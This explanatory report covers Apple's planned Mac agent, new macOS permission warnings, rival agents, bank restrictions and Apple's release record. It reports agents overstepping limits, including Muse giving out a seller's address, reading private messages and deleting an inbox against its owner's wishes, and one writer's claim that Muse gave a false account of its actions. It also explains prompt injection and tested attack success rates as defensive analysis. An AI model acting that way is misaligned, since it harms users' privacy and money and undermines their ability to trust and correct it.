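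A short explanation from the developer, such as "Maccy needs this to paste text", would help by giving users something to compare with the warning, although a dishonest developer could write the same sentence. Apps already have to supply an explanation when they ask for the camera, and Jason Anthony Guy, a blogger whom Tsai quotes, expects Apple to add something similar here.

### Unattended work, and a more favourable view

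Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent, had a different complaint. He wrote that people had asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and that Apple had responded with "new scary alerts". He can't leave an agent alone to build iPhone apps, even on a Mac with no personal data on it.

In macOS 27.3, an agent with At Any Time access, or a full bypass, shouldn't have to ask again before it controls an app. But other permissions still produce their own requests, which someone at the Mac has to confirm. This is a small nuisance on a family computer but a larger one for a developer who keeps erasing test machines. Apple could reasonably offer a simpler setup for Macs that hold nothing private, but malware could exploit it unless Apple required the owner to erase the disk first.

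Viticci had feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access, and was relieved that experienced users could keep it with a few more clicks. He also thinks the change could bring agents more users, because people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with the whole disk could give their agents access to just one folder. Heer, who worries that the warnings will discourage people from using outside software, hadn't considered this, but thinks some kinds of information require Full Disk Access.

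Viticci's prediction depends on whether companies such as Meta and OpenAI adapt their agents to limited access. Apple has told developers to make sure their apps can "gracefully handle" having access to only some folders or apps. For an agent, that means telling the user that it can't see everything, instead of treating the files it can open as the only ones. Private Folders gives those companies an easier way to request less access, but Apple hasn't required them to use it, and an agent's developer can still tell customers to click Bypass System Protections.

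## What goes wrong when an agent acts for its user, and what limits the damage

An agent that has permission to use Mail can still send the wrong email. Suppose the business owner again asks for a spreadsheet of October's invoices. The agent might misread the task and collect the invoices that arrived in October, when the owner meant the ones dated October. It might exceed the task by paying an overdue invoice. Or it might follow an instruction that a stranger placed in one of the documents, an attack called prompt injection.

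Any of these failures could end in an unwanted payment, so the owner may not be able to tell them apart. But they need different remedies. A clarifying question can prevent a misreading, and a spending limit can contain an agent that does too much. An agent that has accepted a stranger's instruction needs limits that hold even when the model is working towards the wrong goal.

### Early mishaps with Meta's Muse

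Meta launched its consumer agent, Muse, in September 2026, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes one of the first mishaps, based on screenshots from Matt Robb, who had asked Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, but Robb hadn't realised that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorisation that Robb had already given.

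A pickup is a normal part of selling a table, so an agent could reasonably take "handle this listing" to include arranging one. Most people would still expect the agent to check before giving their address to a stranger.

In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta employees who used Muse. One had been asking about weather and tides for fishing, and a reply also listed the employee's supposed balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Other staff received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered.

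Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse's built-in prompts, which encourage it to engage users between sessions, appeared to be making it hallucinate, or produce false information that looks real. The hallucinations tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. According to Ma, the out-of-context messages turned out to be hallucinations, so Muse had invented the balances, not leaked them. That is better for privacy, but an agent that invents a bank balance could also act on it, for example by deciding that there is enough money to pay a bill.

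Another employee got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. A Meta spokesperson replied that Android users have to opt in to this, and that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one. Both accounts could be true if the default applied only to a staff version. Muse could have read the message without breaking Signal's encryption, which protects messages as they travel between phones. Once a message arrives, the phone may show its text in a notification, which any app with notification access can read.

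The spokesperson also said that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm their choice in a settings screen. Requiring permission doesn't always prevent disputes over consent, though. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* describes a writer who accused Muse of browsing texts without consent and then giving a false account of its actions.

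These accounts show what can happen but not how often. Meta's employees were testing the product and had a reason to report anything odd, while members of the public may never notice a small mistake. Paul's Reuters report on the launch quotes internal posts describing mixed results, including one from an employee who had found Muse very useful for planning a holiday. In the same report, Shah, a Meta executive, said it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake".

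None of these accounts mentions text planted by an outsider. Most of the evidence on prompt injection comes from tests.

### How prompt injection works

In most software, programmers can keep commands separate from data. A spreadsheet doesn't carry out a sentence that someone types into a cell. But a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page in the same context window, and it has to work out which words are instructions. Developers can label the sources and train the model to give priority to the user, but training only makes this behavior likely, so the model sometimes follows instructions from the page.

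Suppose someone asks an agent to turn an online soup recipe into a shopping list. The page's author has included an instruction for AI assistants to reply in rhyme, and the agent writes the list in rhyme. This is harmless, but the page's author has changed what the agent does for its user.

The danger of a planted instruction depends on what else the agent can do. If it can only summarise pages, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also read private mail and send messages, the instruction could make it send private information to a stranger. The agent in Apple's listing would have all these abilities. An attacker can plant the instruction without access to the Mac by putting it where the agent will read it, such as in an email to the user.

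Permission dialogs offer limited help because they identify the app requesting access, which is the same whether the agent is following instructions from its user or from a web page.

### How often injection succeeds in tests

Testers measure the risk by planting instructions in material an agent will read and counting how often it follows them. They may allow several attempts, since a real attacker can reword a message and try again. Anthropic has published results for several Claude models in its system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. VentureBeat covered the February 2026 results, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covered those from July.

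| Model and test | Size of test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
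| Claude Opus 4.8, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, the same Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

In the February results, the same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface, which is closer to what a Mac agent would do. Safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

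Repeated attempts also helped less than one might expect. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have reached

1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79, or about 79%,

after just eight attempts. In the test they needed 200 to get that far. Some attacks must have worked readily while others failed almost every time, so the details of the task and the planted text probably matter more than persistence.

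By July the figures were much lower, but the tests differ, so the table can't show how much of the drop on graphical interfaces came from better models. Gray Swan's test is a fairer comparison because it covered both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the rate fell by almost two thirds between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

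No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers look for whatever the developer failed to test rather than choosing at random, and they can target many people at once. A planted message that reached 100,000 agents and worked on one in a thousand would affect 100 people.

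According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Careful designers therefore expect an occasional attack to succeed, and they limit what the agent can do when that happens.

### Permission models

In its November listing, Apple asks for strong permission models, sandboxing and transparency. A permission model works best against an agent that exceeds its task. If the business owner's agent has no permission to use the banking app, it can't pay an overdue invoice there, whether it tries to do so unprompted or because of something in a document.

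Permissions don't prevent mistakes in the work an agent is allowed to do. An agent that may edit a spreadsheet can still fill it with the wrong month's data. Separate permissions for reading and sending mail would narrow the risk, but the choice of apps in macOS 27.3 doesn't offer them.

Users may also give agents too much access because they think of them as people. In November, Singapore's authorities warned that people "cannot treat them like human assistants" and give them the same broad access and trust, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026). A human assistant would probably check with the boss before following strange orders in an email, but an agent may not.

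### How a sandbox works

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, and the operating system enforces the limit. When the program tries to open a file, the system checks the sandbox's rules and refuses if they don't allow it. Nothing in the program's code can override the refusal.

Many ordinary Mac apps run in a sandbox every day, long after their engineers have finished testing them.

A sandbox is most useful when an agent runs code. Suppose the agent writes a script to add up the invoices. The sandbox could let the script read the invoice folder and write one new file, with no access to the network. A bug in the script then couldn't delete the owner's photographs, and a planted instruction couldn't make the script send the invoices to anyone. The total could still be wrong, because a sandbox doesn't check whether the agent has understood the task.

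Developers can go further and give the agent a separate computer. Muse runs on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A bad command there can't damage the files on the user's Mac. But if the user signs in to an email account on that machine, the agent can still send email from that account.

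Computer-use agents are hard to sandbox because they work by operating other apps. If the agent tells Mail to delete a message, Mail deletes it using its own access. A sandbox around the agent's code won't stop this unless it also restricts which apps the agent can control.

### Transparency

Muse's users can watch its built-in browser as it works, according to Axios. This can reveal any of the three failures, but it prevents them only if someone is watching and can react in time. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports that the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab had to rush to stop an AI agent that was deleting her inbox against her wishes. She called it a "rookie mistake". Someone who had less expertise or was away from the computer might have lost the whole inbox.

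A useful record of the agent's actions should come from the harness, which carries them out, rather than from the model, which can describe them wrongly. The writer in TechRadar's story said Muse had done this. A list of messages sent and files changed would also help the owner reverse the damage and work out which kind of failure caused it.

### Confirmation before irreversible actions

An agent can also ask for approval before it does something the user can't undo. Meta uses a second agent, Sentinel, to monitor what its agent Muse is about to do. When Muse tries to transfer money, complete a purchase or send an email, Sentinel halts it and asks the user to approve, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet.

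Asking the user for approval is a good defence against overreach and injection, because the user can refuse an action they never requested. It can also catch a misreading if the approval request gives enough detail. A user can't tell from "Allow Muse to send an email?" that the agent has picked the wrong accountant, but they might notice if the request showed the address, the attachment and the total.

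Confirmation doesn't protect against actions that the designers didn't consider risky. The three examples in Mathrubhumi's account don't obviously cover a Marketplace chat message containing a home address, which is the sort of message Robb would have wanted to approve. The monitoring agent can also make mistakes.

Some of the caution can come from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. That leaves fewer bad actions for other protections to catch, but a user can't rely on it as they can on a sandbox.

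### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asked for approval before every action would interrupt the invoice job about 40 times. A user who gave it five such jobs a day would have to answer about 200 requests, nearly all of them about harmless clicks. If the agent asked only before sending the final email in each job, the user would have to answer five requests a day.

Research on computer warnings suggests that people would soon stop reading the 200 prompts. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Anderson and colleagues showed people the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention better.

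But people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox during normal use. Users continued past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious or deceptive sites and a tenth of Firefox's. They continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, but only about a third of Firefox's. A warning's design and how often it is a false alarm may therefore matter as much as people's general impatience.

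Users will probably pay less attention to an agent's requests for approval than to a browser's warnings. Someone who sees a browser warning can usually go to a different site, but someone using an agent wants the job they asked for finished. Approving earlier requests will also have been the right choice almost every time. This is an inference from older studies of different software, but it fits the concern about macOS 27.3 showing alarming messages for harmless utilities.

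The best way to reduce the number of approval requests is to make more actions reversible. An agent can move files to the Trash instead of erasing them, and hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. It then needs approval only for actions such as payments, where a delay or an undo button won't solve the problem. Those requests will be rare enough that the user has a reason to read them.

### Limited credentials

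A limited credential lets an agent do less than a password would. It might be a payment card number that works at one shop for up to £50, or a key that can read a bank balance for a day but can't move money. Mathrubhumi reports that Muse handles transactions using encrypted vaults and surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real payment details.

These limits reduce the loss from all three failures because they apply whatever the agent is trying to do. With the £50 card, a misreading, an unwanted purchase or a planted instruction can cost the user at most £50. The agent can still buy the wrong thing within the limit, and the card doesn't protect a home address or a private message.

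Banks mostly don't offer customers such credentials for outside agents yet, and regulators are worried about people handing over their logins instead. Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, discussed agents in a keynote speech on 19 November, *Advancing the Future of Finance* (Chia, 2026). *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports his warning that consumers should avoid giving agents their financial logins because too few safeguards keep the agents within their instructions. A bank that receives a correct password can't tell whether the customer has authorised the agent, or whether the agent is doing what the customer asked.

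### Which banks block agents

Several large American banks have taken the same view. In October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, as Fortune's Joshua Hong (2026), in *You don’t want rogue agents*, reported. The Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (2026), in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限*, describes what other institutions are doing:

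- Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in for clients. It plans to let outside models read balances and investment research through the Model Context Protocol, but not transfer money.
- Citigroup doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platform.
- Bank of America has also limited agents' access, and its chief executive wants a person to take part in authorising a payment before money leaves an account.

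Banks do therefore block agents, as reported, though the restrictions vary. The evidence that agents have already misused accounts is weaker. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify the Axios report.

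It is also unclear who would be liable for an agent's mistake. Dimon said customers who give an agent access to their accounts must take responsibility for that decision. According to Cailianshe, no US federal law fully settles how to divide responsibility among the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the user. Chia raised the same question in Singapore but did not answer it.

Singapore's central bank plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank see which agent is calling, whom it represents, what it is authorized to do and how reliable it is. The bank could then set terms for that agent and give it its own secure channel, so the customer would never have to share a password.

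An Apple agent that logged in to bank websites with its user's password would probably face the same blocks as Muse. Banks that chose to take part could instead give the agent access through App Intents, by declaring a few actions in their own apps, such as checking a balance, while keeping control of the login and any limits.

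## Rival agents and Apple's timetable

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, about 15 months before the earliest reported release date for Apple's agent, the end of 2027. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI business also have agents that run errands for people, and Anthropic is testing one.

### The agents people can already use

Muse can reserve restaurant tables, book travel and prepare news briefings, according to the Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. It works in Meta's cloud and can also control a user's Mac.

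OpenAI calls its agents Dots. Softonic's *La estrategia de Apple frente a ChatGPT Dots y Meta Muse* treats them as part of ChatGPT and reports that OpenAI recently made them available worldwide. OpenAI has said that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to AiSeek's *Apple plans an autonomous assistant to handle multistep tasks across apps* (2026), a roundup of other outlets' reporting. ChatGPT can also operate a Mac directly.

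Google overhauled its agent, now called Tasks, the same week Bloomberg reported on the job listing. Tasks and Musk's Grok Bot can both make phone calls for their users, which lets them deal with businesses they can't reach through an app or website, such as a hairdresser who only takes bookings by phone.

| Agent | Maker | Status in late November 2026 | Control of a Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Meta | Released in September | Yes |
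| Dots | OpenAI | Released, recently expanded worldwide | Yes, through ChatGPT |
| Tasks | Google | Released, overhauled in mid-November | Google added it to Gemini on 19 November |
| Grok Bot | Elon Musk's AI business | Released | None reported by Bloomberg |
| Duet | Anthropic | In user testing, recently widened | None reported by Bloomberg |

Muse, ChatGPT and Claude are free to download, though that doesn't mean every agent feature in them is free.

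Apple's job listing for a senior engineering manager describes a single agent that works with code, commands, apps and the web. Rivals tend to divide this work among several products. For example, a programmer might use Anthropic's Claude Code to fix a bug and its Duet to plan a trip. A single agent may be more convenient, but it also gives Apple more to finish before it can release anything.

Apple's engineers evidently know the competition. 爱范儿's *AI Agent元年，苹果是最后一个入局的巨头* (2026), a Chinese article that calls Apple the last giant to enter the market, describes a second job listing from mid-November. In it, Apple names Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and asks for applicants who already use such tools in their daily work.

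### App Store rankings and share prices

On 19 November, Muse was the second most popular free app in Apple's App Store, behind TikTok. ChatGPT and Claude were also in the top five. 爱范儿 reports that some agent products already have on the order of ten million users and have begun to earn revenue, but doesn't name them in that passage.

These rankings are good evidence that people are curious about agents, but weaker evidence that people rely on them, because they also count people who download Muse, use it once and never open it again. Many people who install ChatGPT and Claude may also use them only as chatbots, to answer questions.

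Shares in Meta fell by nearly 2% and shares in Anthropic by more than 3% in late trading that evening, after Bloomberg published its report. The timing suggests that some investors saw an Apple agent as a threat. But falls of this size are common. If a share's volatility is 35% a year, its typical daily move is

35% ÷ √252 ≈ 2.2%,

where 252 is the approximate number of trading days in a year. Fewer people trade after the market closes, so a small number of sales can move the price further than usual. Google had also given Gemini control of the Mac earlier that day, which was bad news for the same two companies. The falls tell us little about how well Apple's agent will compete, since the traders knew no more about it than anyone else who had read the article.

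Apple's share price doesn't suggest that investors are very worried about the delay. On 6 December, Lange (2026) reported in *Bloomberg's Mark Gurman Says Apple Is a Year Behind on AI Agents* that the shares had risen almost 28% in 2026. But most of Apple's revenue comes from hardware, so its share price is a poor guide to opinions of its AI.

### The case that Apple is late

Gurman said on a Bloomberg programme released on 4 December that Apple was "a year plus behind the rest on agent development." That is about right for release dates. The gap in quality could be larger, because rivals will keep improving their agents during 2027, or smaller, if Apple's first version matches what they offer by then. Nobody outside Apple has seen how far the work has got.

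Gurman attributes the delay to the way Apple plans its software. 凤凰网's *美媒：AI时代比拼“周更”，苹果12个月模式恐输掉智能体之战* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Bloomberg article, describes how Federighi's software group divides each release into phases lettered A to G. The group settles most of a major system's features by the late summer or early autumn of the year before release, then spends roughly 12 months carrying out the plan. This leaves Apple little room to respond if a competitor introduces something important in the meantime. OpenAI, Google and other competitors release new models or features several times a week. Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, also warns that slow releases could leave Siri trailing.

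On this calendar, Apple would have chosen most features of iOS 28, its main iPhone release for autumn 2027, before it advertised for the agent's engineering manager. Apple had been hiring for related work since May, so the agent may already have been in the plan. Otherwise it would fit better in a later update. An update in December 2027 would match Bloomberg's earliest date, and Apple already planned a December update, iOS 27.3, for 2026.

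Apple's release schedule seems to be becoming more flexible. Apple may release another large update in the spring, according to 凤凰网, and iClarified carried a report in November that Apple was giving iOS 28's engineers more time to build new features. However, Apple had postponed many of the features in 27.3 from September, so an extra release could reflect either faster development or earlier delays.

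The calendar also matters less for parts of an agent that run on servers. Apple could replace the model that plans a task without waiting for a new version of macOS, but it would still need a system update to give the agent a new way to control apps.

### Will users be hard to win back?

Gurman is more worried that people will spend the next year getting used to rival agents. He argued on 20 November that "it's going to be hard to undo that relationship." An agent learns where its user likes to eat, how they travel and which shops they trust, and it is connected to their accounts. Someone who switches to Apple's agent will have to reconnect those accounts and correct mistakes that the old agent had stopped making. They may also remember years of disappointment with Siri.

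The argument is plausible but rests on a comparison with Apple's hold over its customers, which took many years to build. People have photographs, purchases and expensive accessories that work best with an iPhone. After a year with an agent, they may have only a list of preferences and some account connections, which are easier to replace. Muse's success is also evidence against the idea that the first agent to win users will keep them, because Muse became popular when ChatGPT was already well known. Another newcomer could do the same, particularly one that already had its users' mail, calendars and messages.

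Apple has more money at stake in services than in the agent itself. In the quarter to September, its services brought in $31.57 billion at a gross margin of 76%, or about $24 billion in gross profit. Lange suggests this revenue could suffer if agents make purchases and run tasks outside the App Store. Apple takes no commission when someone books a restaurant table or orders groceries through an iPhone app, so it loses nothing directly if an agent does it instead. It would lose more if people stopped subscribing to apps because an agent could do the same work.

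Even then, people would need a device to run the agent on, and 凤凰网 notes that the iPhone could become more important as the way to reach it. But AI companies want to sell hardware too. Someone who relies on OpenAI's agent might find switching to an OpenAI device easier than iPhone users have found switching to Android, because they would keep the same assistant.

### What Apple has in its favour

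Apple makes the operating system, so it can build its agent into every new Mac and iPhone. Users wouldn't have to find and install it, and developers have already declared thousands of actions it could use. A rival has to persuade each company to connect its service, or operate apps through the screen. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *iOS 28*, calls App Intents and Apple's other developer interfaces an excellent technical foundation and expects the agent to arrive with iOS 28.

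Apple's reach may matter more. iPhone revenue for the September quarter was $57.58 billion. At an average price of $1,000, that would be about 58 million phones, nearly six times Muse's reported 10 million downloads. An agent included with a system update could reach far more people than that, though only on devices powerful enough to run it, and not everyone would turn it on.

Apple can also learn from its rivals' mistakes. Its engineers have seen Muse arrange a pickup that the seller didn't expect, for example, and can decide in advance which actions need approval. In *I'm glad Apple isn't hyping up agentic AI (yet)*, Hardawar (2026) argued in June that Apple was right to concentrate on usable features in Siri AI. Learning from rivals has limits, because many of an agent's faults appear only when large numbers of people use it. Meta is already learning from such use, while Apple can study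 only other companies' public failures.

Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, believes Apple could close the gap within a year by using AI coding tools to rewrite its software. This is possible because the tools have made programming much faster, but Apple's rivals have the same tools, and some of them make the tools. Faster programming would also do little to shorten the delay that Gurman describes, which comes from planning and approval as much as from writing code.

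The hardest part of Rana's forecast to judge is what would count as catching up. In October, Mendes (2026) pointed out in *Apple is finally catching up with Siri, but the goalposts are moving* that expectations of assistants were changing just as Siri improved. An agent that matched today's Muse would be impressive in 2026 but might seem ordinary by the end of 2027.

### The Siri that Apple promised in 2024

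Apple's record on Siri is the best available evidence of how well it keeps to its AI timetables. In June 2024, the company announced a more personal Siri that would draw on a user's messages, emails and other data, understand what was on the screen, and take actions in and across apps. In one of Apple's examples, a friend sends a new address in a message and the user asks Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. Apple said it would introduce its new AI features over the following year.

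| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple announces the personalised Siri |
| March 2025 | Apple postpones it, and Mike Rockwell takes over the work |
| June 2025 | Apple says at its developer conference that it needs more time |
| September 2026 | Apple releases Siri AI |
| December 2026 | Planned release of actions that take several steps in Apple's own apps |
| Spring 2027 | Planned opening of the new integrations with other companies' apps |

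The delay was embarrassing because Apple had already advertised the features. Apple admitted in June 2025 that they weren't ready (Liedtke, *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI*, 2025), and by August they were expected in 2026 (MacRumors, *Apple Hiring for 'Answers' Team Working on 'ChatGPT-Like Search'*, 2025). Federighi said the first version hadn't been reliable enough, so Apple had moved to a new design.

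Siri AI came out 27 months after the announcement and about 15 months after Apple's original release window ended. Some people waited longer because Apple added languages in stages, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish arriving in late October. The wait for wide-ranging actions in other companies' apps will be close to three years if Apple keeps to its spring date.

When Siri AI arrived, it did not fully deliver what Apple had promised. In an article retold by 凤凰网, Gurman describes a conversation in which a friend sent him a map link to a frozen yogurt shop and they agreed on a time to meet. With the friend's name, the place and the time all on the screen, he asked Siri to add the meeting to his calendar. Siri asked him for the date, the time and a title, and missed the location. His request was almost the same kind as Apple's contact card example from 2024.

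One reporter's failed request doesn't show how often Siri AI makes such mistakes, and Viticci thought it was much better than the old Siri. But if the new assistant still misses details in a short conversation, Apple has a lot to fix before it can trust an agent with someone's invoices.

If the agent slipped by the same 15 months, it would arrive around March 2029. That date illustrates the risk, but there are reasons to expect a shorter delay. Apple spent much of those 15 months replacing a design that didn't work, and it can now build on the replacement. It also hasn't advertised the agent, so it can postpone the release privately. But a computer-use agent is harder to build than the Siri of 2024, and Apple has less experience making one.

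### Ternus, Federighi and Rockwell

John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, has reportedly decided that the company needs to move faster. He pressed Federighi in a closed-door meeting for a more ambitious plan to turn Siri into an agent, according to Gurman's account, which is summarised in *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia* (Montoro, 2026). Gurman also reports that Ternus is more critical of Apple's position in private than his optimistic public remarks suggest.

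Many outlets, including iClarified and Cult of Mac, repeated this story, but all of them rely on Gurman. He doesn't name his sources, and the account of a private meeting presumably came from an attendee or someone an attendee told. Apple hasn't confirmed it.

Ternus's public comments are consistent with the report, though milder. On an earnings call on 2 November, he described Siri AI as "primarily request-based today" and said its design left room for it to do more over time. These comments don't commit Apple to an agent or a date.

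Pressure from a chief executive can free up staff and settle arguments between departments. It can also lead a company to announce something before it works, as Apple did in 2024.

Rockwell, who is in charge of rebuilding Siri, may leave the role before the work is finished. He previously led development of the Vision Pro headset, and he "continues to seriously consider stepping down", according to a Gurman report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026). He could give up the role during 2027 or leave Apple entirely, and Gurman considers either a major blow. This report also relies on unnamed sources.

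Two executives, Amar Subramanya and Sebastien Marineau, could take over his responsibilities. Apple hired Subramanya in December 2025, when it announced that its previous AI chief, John Giannandrea, was stepping down. Marineau is a deputy to Federighi, and Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, reports that some at Apple see him as a possible successor to Federighi.

Changing Siri's leader in the year Apple hopes to release its agent could easily delay the release by some months, since a new head might want to revise the plan. The disruption might be smaller if Subramanya took over, because he already runs the group that builds Apple's foundation models and worked on the Gemini assistant at Google, according to 凤凰网's *古尔曼：苹果Siri负责人考虑明年卸任，或离开公司* (2026). Rockwell may also stay. He was still in charge of Siri seven months after Gurman first reported, in April, that he was thinking of leaving.

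## Whether Apple is favouring its own agent

Apple controls what other companies' agents can do on a Mac, and it is building an agent that will compete with them. Some critics of macOS 27.3 therefore suspect Apple of using the new warnings to hold rivals back. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing, where a company that runs a platform gives its own products better terms than it gives competitors.

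Bloomberg's Mark Gurman summed up the dispute on X as "Apple cites security; Some users see anti-competitiveness", according to EconoTimes' *Apple Is Said to Build Own AI Agent* (2026).

### Who is complaining

Bloomberg, in an article reprinted by The Straits Times, attributes the suspicion to "some AI companies and users" but names none of them. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have made the accusation in public. They may have a reason to keep quiet, since all four rely on Apple's App Store to reach iPhone users.

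Most of the named critics are independent developers and writers. One of them, Matt Ronge, whom Tsai quotes, believes that Apple aimed the new dialog at agents such as Muse and Dots, and that other developers are "caught in the cross fire". His complaint is as much about a badly aimed security measure as about favouritism.

OpenAI has complained about a different Apple product, the ChatGPT integration that Apple added to Siri in December 2024. MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) describes a court filing in OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. OpenAI found the integration's results disappointing, and MacRumors notes that users first had to complete a multistep opt-in process. This suggests that setup steps can deter users, but the evidence is weak. The integration may have done badly for other reasons, and OpenAI had a motive to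 play down its value because SpaceXAI argues that the arrangement harmed competition.

### The case for Apple

The danger is real, and Apple had a recent example. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reads Apple's October notice as a response to Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., who claimed that Muse had uploaded his Messages database without permission. Meta said Muse could do this only if the user had turned on both Full Disk Access and a Muse setting called the Messages Connector. Aten said he had declined the connector and later found it switched on. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce this and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If so, even someone who writes about technology for a living gave an agent his private messages without realising it, which is what Apple says it wants to prevent.

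Apple also warned investors in its annual report of 3 November that agents could exceed their approved access and complete transactions that users can't easily undo. The warning covered Apple's own tools as well as other companies', EconoTimes reports. Companies list many risks in these reports, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Apple is deeply concerned.

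The new controls are too mild to shut rivals out. Users can still grant full access, permissions granted earlier still apply, and the default button in the Full Disk Access dialog leads to a choice of folders, so the easiest option gives an agent some access. A company that only wanted to obstruct competitors would also have had little reason to build Private Folders.

The controls could even help rivals if, as Viticci suggests, they persuade wary users to try an outside agent with limited access.

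The warnings also apply to clipboard managers and other utilities that don't compete with any Apple agent. This fits a broad security rule better than a plan to hurt particular companies, though Apple may have had such a plan and accepted that it would affect other developers too.

### The case for the critics

The critics' best evidence is how Apple treats Siri. Viticci says that Siri AI has broad access to users' data but doesn't go through the same permission process as rival agents or appear in the Full Disk Access list. He has some sympathy for the argument that this is convenient for Apple. Heer adds that in macOS 27, Siri and Apple Intelligence can use an app's data unless the user excludes that app. Rival agents need the user to grant them access first.

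Heer expects Apple to keep exempting Siri from the new hurdles. He asks why most people would risk using an outside program that can "read and monitor everything" when the built-in assistant already has their personal information and needs no setup.

Apple can answer that its customers already trust it. Because it makes the operating system, it could read their files without Siri, so a warning about Siri's access would add little. This is a good answer to the risk that an agent's maker is dishonest, but it doesn't address the risk that an honest company's agent misreads a request or obeys an instruction planted in an email. Apple has acknowledged to investors that its own agent could make those mistakes.

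The exemptions also support the critics' case, because the entitlements in the Apple notice that Tsai quotes are for backup apps and assistive technology, not agents. There is a security reason to treat agents differently, since they make their own decisions, while a backup app does one predictable job and a screen reader follows its user from moment to moment. But developers can't get easier access for their agents by being careful. A company with a strong sandbox and years of good test results would get the same red confirmations as an unknown company.

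Heer also questions whether Apple applies its concern about privacy consistently. Apple justified the restrictions partly by the privacy of the people users write to, but iCloud backups by default include a user's message history, which Apple can decrypt. A user can turn on stronger encryption, but the people they write to may not have done so. The risks differ because an agent, unlike a backup, can send messages to strangers, but Apple evidently accepts some risk to other people's privacy from its own service.

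Even so, Heer doubts that Apple is acting to protect Siri. He is concerned about the effect, because he thinks Siri would not have stayed so bad for a decade if outside assistants had been able to compete with it on Apple's devices. Rivals could lose users in the same way again, whatever Apple's reasons.

### How much the extra steps could cost rivals

Apple hasn't published figures on how many people abandon the new process. As an illustration, suppose that 3% of those who reach each of the ten added steps give up there. The share who finish would be

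0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, or about 74%,

so an agent would lose about a quarter of the people who started. If only 1% gave up at each step, it would lose about 10%.

Neither result would show whether the warnings work as Apple intends. Apple's policy succeeds when someone stops because they have understood the danger. But if they already understood it and stop out of irritation, the rival loses a user and safety doesn't improve. Apple could tell these cases apart with a survey, or by checking whether people who finish can explain what they have allowed.

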